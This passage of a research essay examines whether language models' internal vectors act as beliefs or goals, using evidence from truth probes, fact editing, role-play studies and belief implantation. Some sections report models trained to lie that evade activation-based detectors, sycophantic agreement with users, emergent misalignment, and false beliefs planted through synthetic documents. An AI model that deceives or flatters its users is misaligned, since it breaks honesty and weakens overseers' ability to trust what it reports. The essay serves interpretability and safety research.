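To test for use, a researcher removes the information, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the system does its task less well. Removing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore considers every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, and requires an intervention that makes all of them less certain. These probes should usually be linear and no larger than necessary. Harding treats these restrictions, which resemble the limits on alignment maps, as provisional. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard. In "The man with the children waves at us", the same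 vector may record that "man" is singular and that "children" is plural, so an intervention on one fact could disturb the other.

The condition about misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Some state must then lead the later layers to process the word as a verb. Information alone can't make a state wrong in this way, as Baker and colleagues show with a person who puts on glasses that flip everything she sees. Her visual system carries as much information about an object's position as before, since flipping an image loses none, but her state is wrong because she uses it to reach left for an object on her right.

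*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's separate condition for misrepresentation and objects to making representation relative to a task. Harding leaves the choice of task to the researcher, partly to avoid the question of whether a model's states have any meaning apart from human interpretation. For beliefs, the objection about tasks is the more serious one. A person can use the belief that it is raining to answer a question, choose a coat or cancel a picnic. If researchers show that a model uses a state in one task they picked, they have found only a small part of the role a belief plays.

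### Four criteria for belief

Harding's conditions apply to any property, including grammatical ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria specifically for belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, the state usually marks true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** the model's states are consistent with one another, survive rephrasing, and extend to sentences built with words such as "and" and "not".
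- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model tends to use the state as a belief when it produces text.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no single criterion is enough, and their earlier experiments show why accuracy alone is insufficient. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, mostly on simple statements without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

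| Layer | Ordinary scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly 40–60%. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and the probes trained without negated sentences scored below that. The probes in the last column were trained on the ordinary versions of the same facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies, but they still did not do much better than guessing.

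A probe can do worse than chance if it has learned something that matches truth only in sentences without "not". Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an account of this in 2024, which *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes and tests. Let T be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let P be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. In a simplified version of the account, activations contain one direction that follows T and another that follows T × P. In sentences without "not", the two directions agree, so a probe trained on them can learn either. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, so T = 1, but T × P = −1. A probe that learned only T × P will get every negated sentence wrong, and one that adds the two directions equally will get 1 − 1 = 0, so it can't classify the sentence as true or false.

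Coherence is not enough either. Collin Burns and colleagues had devised a method called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it which sentences are true. The probe sees the activations for pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and gives each sentence a probability. If these are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training reduces

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

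The first term is zero when the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80% with this method. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, their probes reduced both terms almost to zero, but their accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

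The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Suppose a probe gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. The first term of the loss is 0 and the second is 0.0001, the same as for a probe that gives 0.99 to every true sentence and 0.01 to every false one. At layer 56, the real probes gave an average probability of 0.990 to sentences without "not" and 0.012 to sentences with it. Burns and colleagues' method of rescaling the activations should have hidden which sentences were negated, but it didn't work here.

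Any property that belongs to exactly one sentence in each pair can satisfy the formula, such as being what most Westerners believe or what a particular person believes. Better rescaling would not change this. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that for any probe this method finds, an arbitrary other probe scores equally well. The formula also penalizes moderate answers more than extreme ones. The penalty is 0.16 for answers of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the probe's numbers do not measure the model's degrees of belief.

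### Separating the network from the interpreter

Herrmann and Levinstein say openly that they want two things from a belief-like state: it should play the role of a belief in the model, and it should be useful to the people studying the model. For an engineer, both are reasonable. But if some criteria hold only because they suit the interpreter, a state that fails them could still be a belief. Their reasons for the four criteria divide as follows:

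| Criterion | Reason that concerns the network | Reason that concerns the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Beliefs guide what a system does | None |
| Coherence | A system's beliefs form one rough picture of the world | Measuring the same belief twice should give the same result |
| Accuracy | True beliefs help to explain the model's success | Truth is easier to test than reasonableness |
| Uniformity | A single kind of state would represent truth | Researchers can read beliefs on new subjects |

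Uniformity is the requirement that depends most on the interpreter. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, and they accept that what satisfies it will change as methods improve. If a model stored truth in different places for different subjects, and someone then discovered a rule for where to look, the model would count as uniform although nothing in it had changed. The discovery can't have given the model beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of truth.

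The data-type account suggests a version of uniformity that doesn't depend on probes. Representation independence allows beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers to have different formats and still be the same type, as long as the network's operations treat them alike. For example, someone deciding whether to walk to a restaurant combines a belief about the weather with one about the distance. If a network's later layers combine two states in this way, there is some reason to count them as one type, even if no simple probe can read both. The case is weaker if the network never combines them, however well a single probe works.

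The belief role requires a state to respond to the truth, and accuracy on well-known facts is evidence that it does. Herrmann and Levinstein choose truth as their standard because it is easier to test and better explains success. They grant that a philosopher might prefer to ask whether a model's beliefs are reasonable, since whoever controls its training data could trick it into false ones. But a false belief can still play the role of a belief. A network trained on an atlas full of errors could have false beliefs about geography and use them just as other networks use true ones. The rewired thermostat also started with a false belief, and that state was a belief because the sensor would correct it.

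Hofweber and colleagues tie belief more closely to truth. They argue that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas imagining something false is not a defect. Pre-training adjusts a model's states to help it predict text, which a false state can also do. So a model that has only been pre-trained may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth the standard for its states and turn them into beliefs.

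This view makes a state's type depend on its history. Two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, if only one of them got its weights from training for truthfulness. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a related argument that the aim of training doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth in many areas. That shows a pre-trained model could track truth, but Hofweber and colleagues could agree and still deny that truth is the standard for its states. However, the two identical networks would respond the same way to every input and intervention. History may affect whether a false state is a mistake, but not the operations that the data-type account uses to identify types.

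Coherence can also come from the probe rather than the network. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, so finding that they do is not evidence that the network is coherent. To test the network itself, researchers would change one state and check whether related states change to match.

The use criterion concerns only the network, but it is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive, though the two will produce very different text. Researchers therefore need some idea of a model's goals to predict how changing a belief should affect its output. The same trade-off made the ice-cream seller's bets ambiguous.

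The four criteria don't include whether evidence changes the state, which is what best separates beliefs from goals. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that a model may revise its beliefs as it reads a prompt, but they leave open whether to add a criterion for this. The omission also makes it hard to use the list to tell belief from acceptance, such as a lawyer's reliance on a client's story. Friedman and Duede explain that philosophers separate the two by their causes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Researchers could keep the evidence in a prompt fixed, raise the stakes, and see whether the state changes. Standard probes aren't designed for this test, since their training data contain only sentences and labels.

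### Whether evidence writes the state

In some artificial tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what evidence ought to write. Suppose a hidden source is either "wet" or "dry", and has a 0.2 chance of switching after each symbol that it prints. It prints U with probability 0.9 when wet and 0.3 when dry. An observer starts with even odds and sees a U. The probability of wet becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

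After a possible switch, the probability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A second U raises it to about 0.85. Each sequence of symbols determines one correct value for this probability, and an observer needs that value to predict the next symbol as well as possible.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from sources of this kind. One source had three hidden states, so the observer's probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that reproduced this fractal. The network had seen only the symbols and had been trained only to predict the next one.

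This is better evidence than an ordinary truth probe provides, because the researchers knew how each new symbol should change the probabilities. A feature that only correlated with truth in a few hundred sentences would be unlikely to match the whole pattern. The linear map is still a probe, so by itself it shows that the activations contain the right probabilities, not that the network uses them to predict. Real text also has no known source from which to calculate the correct beliefs.

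For ordinary language, Schouten and colleagues tested whether premises change a model's state in roughly the right direction. One of their questions was whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. They gave the model relevant premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, then used a probe on its state to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. With one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average probability was 0.49 without premises, 0.91 when the premises supported the answer, and 0.11 when they contradicted it.

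The probe also responded to sentences that should have made no difference. On average, an unrelated premise changed the probability by 56% as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters changed it by 43% as much. For probes trained on examples without premises, irrelevant text often had about as much effect as relevant text. So both evidence and irrelevant text change this state. Irrelevant influences also change people's beliefs, though it would be unusual for random letters to change someone's mind about daylight. The probes may be partly at fault, since a different direction might pick out a state that responds more selectively.

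The researchers then tested inference in Llama 2 13B by shifting the activations for a premise towards "false" along the direction that a probe had found, without changing the text. Conclusions that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that it contradicted became more probable. Contrast-consistent search lacks this test of coherence, in which the network itself carries the change from one sentence to the next. The effect was modest, and the researchers measured it with the same kind of probe, so it shows one belief-like state influencing another but not what the model would then say.

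### Whether the network reads the state

The clearest intervention on a belief-like state was on a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in Othello from the earlier moves, without giving it the board. Chalmers describes how the researchers used probes to find the activity that encoded a black tile on the square e4, then changed it to the pattern for a white tile. The network's next moves fit a board with a white tile there. Legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of the tiles, so damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this result.

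According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), such an experiment needs to establish that later operations respond to what a state is about. The Othello network does well on this test and has all three parts of the belief role in a small way. It forms an internal board state from earlier moves, updates that state with each new move, and uses it to choose the next move. But the network deals only with the board, so the experiment can't show whether it would use such a state for anything else.

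Experiments that edit facts start from the model's output instead. Before editing a language model called GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where to make the edit. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those just before the output, so the researchers edited that layer.

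Chalmers points out that this method relies almost entirely on use, whereas probing relies on information. The edited model's failure to name the tower when the prompt started from Rome shows that a state can affect several outputs without cohering with the model's other states. The model may still have believed before the edit that the tower was in Paris. It might store the fact twice, once under the tower and once under the city, and the edit might have changed only one copy. In that case the original states could have been coherent until the edit made them inconsistent. To find out, researchers would need to edit both copies and prompt the model in both directions.

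In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a state that marks truth in general. They averaged a model's activations separately for true and false statements, and took the difference between the averages as a "truth direction". According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark then asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, moved its activations along the direction, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. Schouten and colleagues report that the direction found by this simple method did more to make the model call false statements true than the directions from other probes did.

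That result went beyond probes that only read information. But the model's task was to say whether a statement was true, so the direction might have controlled the answer to that question and little else. The umbrella example is a harder test because the question is about what to take, and the model has to use a fact that the question doesn't mention. Marks and Tegmark also found cases where the direction for ordinary sentences about cities differed from the one for negated sentences.

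### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has explained some of these failures and found new ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only the more capable models it tested had truth directions that stayed consistent under changes such as negation. It leaves open whether the models use these directions. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every pair was ranked backwards.

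In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated statements at layers 4 to 10, but did well from the middle layers onward. At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated sentences accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 their shares were equal, and in later layers the general direction dominated. So an early layer may represent whether Paris and France are associated, before the model has processed "not". This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed in the last few layers of a larger model.

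Probes did worse on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there in another form. Probes for arithmetic also got worse with each extra step in the sum. It would be odd to conclude from this that the model has beliefs about short lists but not long ones. It may store the result of a count in a different format, or work it out only when needed.

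The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. Such questions also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts about cities. Perhaps a model forms a judgement about a sentence only when asked for one. If so, probes of bare statements might detect something that comes before belief.

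*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, also worked on empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, they scored about 0.55, little better than chance. A probe trained on all of these together worked on each of them. The researchers conclude that models contain some directions that follow truth on almost every subject and others that follow it on only one.

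They then tested which of these directions a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses to answer 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one subject raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the same shift along the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

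This is direct evidence that a direction can be uniform across subjects without being the one the model uses most. An interpreter who wanted one probe for every subject would choose the general direction, but the model's answers seem to depend more on the specific ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a combination of specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. The evidence isn't strong, since the effects were small and the general direction also reflected whether the model was flattering a user, which has little to do with factual questions. But it is a good reason not to treat uniformity as a test of what the network believes.

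Some researchers also question whether truth probes have the right categories. A probe with two possible answers must classify every sentence as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two answers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) investigates which parts of fourteen small models write the truth direction and which parts degrade it. This investigation is closer to what the data-type account requires because it covers the operations as well as their result.

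A probe for belief should also keep working when a model says something it doesn't believe. *Did you lie?* trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed otherwise. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector that used activations did much worse when the lying came from training. Either the training changed the states that the detectors read, or the detectors had been reading something that accompanies lying on request rather than the belief itself.

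By late 2026, there is good evidence that language models have states that carry information about truth, and some evidence that premises change these states and that the states affect conclusions and answers. But the evidence comes from different vectors in different models. Schouten and colleagues tested updating and inference but not what the model would say, and Ying and colleagues tested answers but not whether evidence had produced the vectors they used. To call a particular vector in a language model a belief, researchers would need to run all of these tests on that vector, and then check that it doesn't represent something the model is merely supposing or attributing to someone else.

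## Telling belief from supposition, role-play and the beliefs of others

A model that plans deliveries might read "the bridge is closed" in a traffic report, as a supposition in someone's argument for moving the depot, in a novel, or in a note about what a driver called Omar thinks. The content is the same each time, but the model should use it differently. If it believes the sentence, it should send the van another way. If it only supposes the sentence, it should work out what follows but ignore the supposition when it plans the route. If the sentence comes from a novel, the model should apply it only to the story. If only Omar believes it, the model should expect him to take the longer route, even if the bridge is open.

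Comparing such cases is the best test of attitude type, because a state that tracks only content will be the same in all of them. The data-type account predicts that the network's later operations will differ between the cases, but not that the network stores a marker such as "supposed" next to the content. A marker, like the word "target" in a thermostat's memory, could produce the difference if later steps read it. But the network could also store only the content, and a later step could select the operation based on the question and the surrounding text.

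### Telling a model that it is someone else

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false, so anyone who wants examples of lying models has to find out what the models believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried this by prompting Google's Gemini models with a false identity or an invented situation, then following up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?"

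| Prompt | Response to the follow-up |
|---|---|
| A plain statement that the model is Qwen, a rival model | Usually still claimed to be Qwen |
| "Pretend you are Qwen" | Went back to being Gemini |
| A dramatic scenario from MASK, a test of honesty | Almost always went back to being Gemini |

In one MASK scenario, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its own posture and steady voice as a novelist would. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt, but it isn't clear that the model believed those facts. When the researchers asked larger models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the models mostly said no. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often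 guessed an AI safety researcher.

It was much harder to get Gemini to abandon the plain statement that it was Qwen. It did so only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safety training. Smith and colleagues conclude that the statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and in informal trials neither did telling the model that it was an obviously fictional character. Since "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction, its weaker effect counts against the other explanation they considered, that Gemini was just obeying its instructions.

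They remain unsure how to label these cases. Asking whether a scenario is realistic may make the model consider the matter for the first time, so the answer is poor evidence of what it assumed earlier. Researchers can usually check a belief by rephrasing the question, but a model keeping up a lie will also pass that check. A model in a conversation does little except talk, so researchers have few actions to compare with its words.

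The two Qwen prompts come close to a fixed-content test, since "I am Qwen" is the content of both. The follow-up cancels only one of them, which is the kind of difference in later processing that the data-type account predicts. But a simpler explanation is that a model could respond correctly to both prompts just by following the conversation, since "Stop roleplaying" refers to something only if the prompt has set up a role. The evidence would be more convincing if Gemini relied on being Qwen in a task that never mentioned identity, such as telling a customer which company's website lists its prices.

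### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined behavioural tests with truth probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested it on false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert each claim and then asked whether it was sure. Separately, they asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

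| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment happens when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The first two rows use the same claims and characters. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it uses different claims, and its probe score comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities.

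The model in the first row played the character well, giving the character's identity 98% of the time and standing by claims that were true both in the character's time and now 65% of the time. But it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. So it seems to have kept speaking as Darwin without relying on what Darwin believed. After Open Character Training, the model defended the character's false claims much more often and also denied modern facts more often than the original model did.

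Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible a sentence sounds, which is a particular worry with claims that educated people once accepted. The probe scores agreed to some extent with the model's behaviour. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

A belief should also affect behaviour that nobody trained. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions that someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are worthless, might have. On the parts of a clinical questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief. We would expect this if the models had acquired the belief, but also if they had inferred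 a character from the reactions and were playing it.

### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Researchers can also try to give a model a false belief without asking it to play a role. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts, written by another model, that take some falsehood for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each falsehood, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set implied that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

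They measured "belief depth" in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was robustness, or whether the model still affirms the claim when researchers tell it that its training included something false, or when a second model argues against the claim over four turns. The third was whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for things it learned in the ordinary way.

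Models trained on the documents did well on all three measures unless the falsehood contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Someone who only supposed the law was true would behave in much the same way. Models given only a persuasive prompt also used the claim widely, but often abandoned it under pressure. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed to produce general beliefs.

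The third measure included a search for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, and trained probes to tell true from false on every subject except the one used for testing. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. One of these probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored the falsehoods as suppositions. However, the synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up a trace of their style. Under representation independence, the falsehoods could still be beliefs even if the model stored them in an unusual form.

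In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training example put a false claim in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the claim was true. They then tested the model on new claims. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

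This is close to a fixed-content test, since both models read the same sentence in the same place. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always attributed the claim to its source, as one does with a premise. The trained model often stated the claim as its own knowledge and invented supporting evidence. But under repeated challenge, it abandoned the claim more easily than models trained on documents about that one claim.

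Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation vector is pushing the model towards. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up often. When the trained model processed a false claim inside the tag, these words were as rare as with true claims. So the tag works as a marker of type, because training gave the network operations that respond to it. It is less clear whether it marks belief or absorbed pretence. A novelist describing a closed bridge needn't be thinking "false" either, so the lens results don't distinguish the two. The researchers say that they use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes".

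### Whether truth probes follow the context or the world

Schouten and colleagues measured how premises affect truth probes. This effect can't be used to distinguish belief from supposition, because supposing a premise should affect a conclusion as much as believing it would. But a belief should continue to affect answers after the argument is over, whereas a supposition should not.

Two studies of Llama 3.3 70B suggest that a prompt presenting a claim as fact affects what probes classify as true more than a prompt introducing a character who would assert it. When Slocum and colleagues gave the model persuasive prompts for a false claim, probes usually classified the claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in what their probes classified as true when prompts told the model to be a historical figure. The comparison is rough because the studies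 used different probes and sentences.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* points out that a model that answers from a false passage is right to do so in a reading exercise but wrong in a test of general knowledge. A probe that classifies the false claim as true may therefore be detecting what the passage implies. This matters for the persuaded models, whose probe readings looked like belief even though the models often dropped the claim when someone argued with them.

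### What story characters believe

If a model works out that Omar thinks the bridge is closed, it has a belief about Omar. That belief differs in content from the belief that the bridge is closed, but it is the same type of attitude. Experiments on story characters therefore don't directly compare two types of attitude in the model. But they do show how a network keeps a sentence available for one purpose without using it for another.

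*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed the story with the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then trained probes on the model's attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, to predict whether the statement was true in the story and whether Noor believed it. In Mistral-7B, many heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most were no better than guessing about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers was over 80% accurate.

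To see whether the model used this information, the researchers shifted the heads' activations towards the pattern for a false sentence that the character believes. Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where the character was mistaken and fell from 95% to 85% on the others. Random shifts had almost no effect. The word "self" in the paper's title overstates the finding, because the probes for it tracked what had happened in the story, and a model can keep track of the milk in Noor's jug without believing that Noor exists.

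Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out more of the mechanism in Llama-3-70B. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the character and container labels with the drink. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model uses her label and the container's to find the drink's label, "second", and then uses that label to retrieve "coffee".

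The researchers tested this with another story in which Carla goes first and pours tea. They copied the activations at the end of that story's question into the original run. Copying them in the last layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. In those layers the activations carried the instruction "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

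These steps are not specific to belief, since finding out what Carla poured would need the same labels. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested directly whether models have a special mechanism for belief. They compared a person who misses a change with a photograph taken before the change, and with a Python variable that holds a copy of a list from before someone edited it. The person's belief, the photograph and the copy can all be out of date. In Qwen2.5-14B, much the same attention heads registered this in each case, and the effects of intervening on them correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 between tasks. A shift calculated from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from beliefs.

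These heads evidently detect that a record differs from the present state of the world, whatever kind of record it is. The model may still treat beliefs and photographs differently in other ways. Unlike a photograph, a person with an outdated belief will look in the wrong place, but every task was only about what the record contained. An investigator who tests only one operation can mistake two types for one, like the investigator who took a circular list for a stack. Sahin and colleagues accept that there may be further processing specific to belief.

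### A stored marker or a difference in processing

The most direct evidence comes from Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. The models they tested read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers first used questions about belief to find the part of the activations that carried the colour. In three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, that part also controlled answers about reality, 87% to 95% as well as it controlled answers about belief. So the part that carries the colour doesn't determine whether the model treats it as Anna's belief or as fact.

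They found that difference at the end of the question. They took a separate text about someone's belief that another object was green, and copied one component of its activations into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with "red". The model then always answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. If the component had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". A different component switched answers from belief to reality. In one model, deleting the belief component during ordinary runs cut correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, while control deletions did almost nothing. That makes it unlikely that the component is a parasite feature, which a model can do without.

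As the data-type account predicts, the content is shared and the difference lies in later processing. The models also fill in the colour in a way that matches part of the role of belief. When a text described only what a character had seen, changing what she saw changed the belief the model attributed to her in about 99% of cases.

The activations also contain something like a marker. In one model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. Steele and colleagues didn't test whether later steps use this information. They may well use it, because a component that selects Anna's colour has to distinguish "blue" from "red" somehow, and a label on each word would be a convenient way to do that. But the model could also find the right word by its place in the sentence or its link to Anna's name. Researchers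 could test this by erasing the information about the clause, leaving the colours unchanged, and checking whether the model still picked the right one.

There is good evidence that the network processes what a text attributes to Anna differently from what it states as fact, but the evidence that it stores and uses a marker of this difference is still incomplete. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fiction and counterfactuals, which are closer to supposition. But "in reality" is also part of the text, and a model can report that the cup is red in a story without holding any view about a real cup. Nobody has yet run the same interventions on a sentence that a model accepts in one case and merely supposes in another, and then tested how each affects a decision such as which way to send the van.

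## Testing whether a vector plays the role of a goal

If the delivery model believes that a parcel is at the hospital, it can close the job. If it has the same content as a goal, it still has to send the van. On the data-type account, the difference again lies in what the system does with the state, and four operations make up most of the role of a goal:

- The system compares the state with its picture of the world, and stops working on it when the two match.
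- It uses the state to choose among means, such as the road it believes leads to the hospital.
- When one means fails, because the bridge is shut, it keeps the state and looks for another road.
- It doesn't overwrite the state just because the world is different. News that the parcel is still in the depot leaves the goal alone.

The last operation distinguishes goals from beliefs, since the same news should change a belief about where the parcel is. Two other operations, choosing among means and trying another when one fails, distinguish goals from habits. A model with a habit of sending hospital parcels up the north road would keep doing so even after the road no longer led to the hospital.

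The thermostat's target plays part of this role. It stays the same in cold weather, but the thermostat has only a heater, so it can't choose between ways of reaching the target or switch to another when the heater breaks.

### What the methods could reach in 2025

Chalmers reviewed the main methods for reading attitudes from networks and found them better suited to beliefs than to goals. He suggested that researchers might extend causal tracing, the method that located the Eiffel Tower fact, to sentences beginning "My goal is that". But a state that produces such a sentence could be a belief about the model's goals or only a habit of speech, rather than a goal.

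Probes need labeled data. Researchers can label sentences as true or false, but they have no comparable labels for a network's goals, and Chalmers doesn't see how to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler parts, don't need labels, but he finds it unclear whether those parts include attitudes.

Researchers have since used the network's own behaviour in place of the missing labels. They record what an agent later does, or which of two tasks a model picks, and train a probe to predict this from earlier activations. The probe may still pick up a habit, or a belief that happens to predict the same choices, so researchers have to intervene to test what it finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes it as still unclear whether methods for looking inside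 networks can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Why amplifying a vector proves little

The usual intervention is steering, in which researchers strengthen a vector and watch what the model does. The best-known examples come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

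*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, each *f* is how active that feature is at the moment, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises errors in the sum. It also penalises activity, which pushes most of the *f*s to zero. The longest list had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at a time on average.

One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

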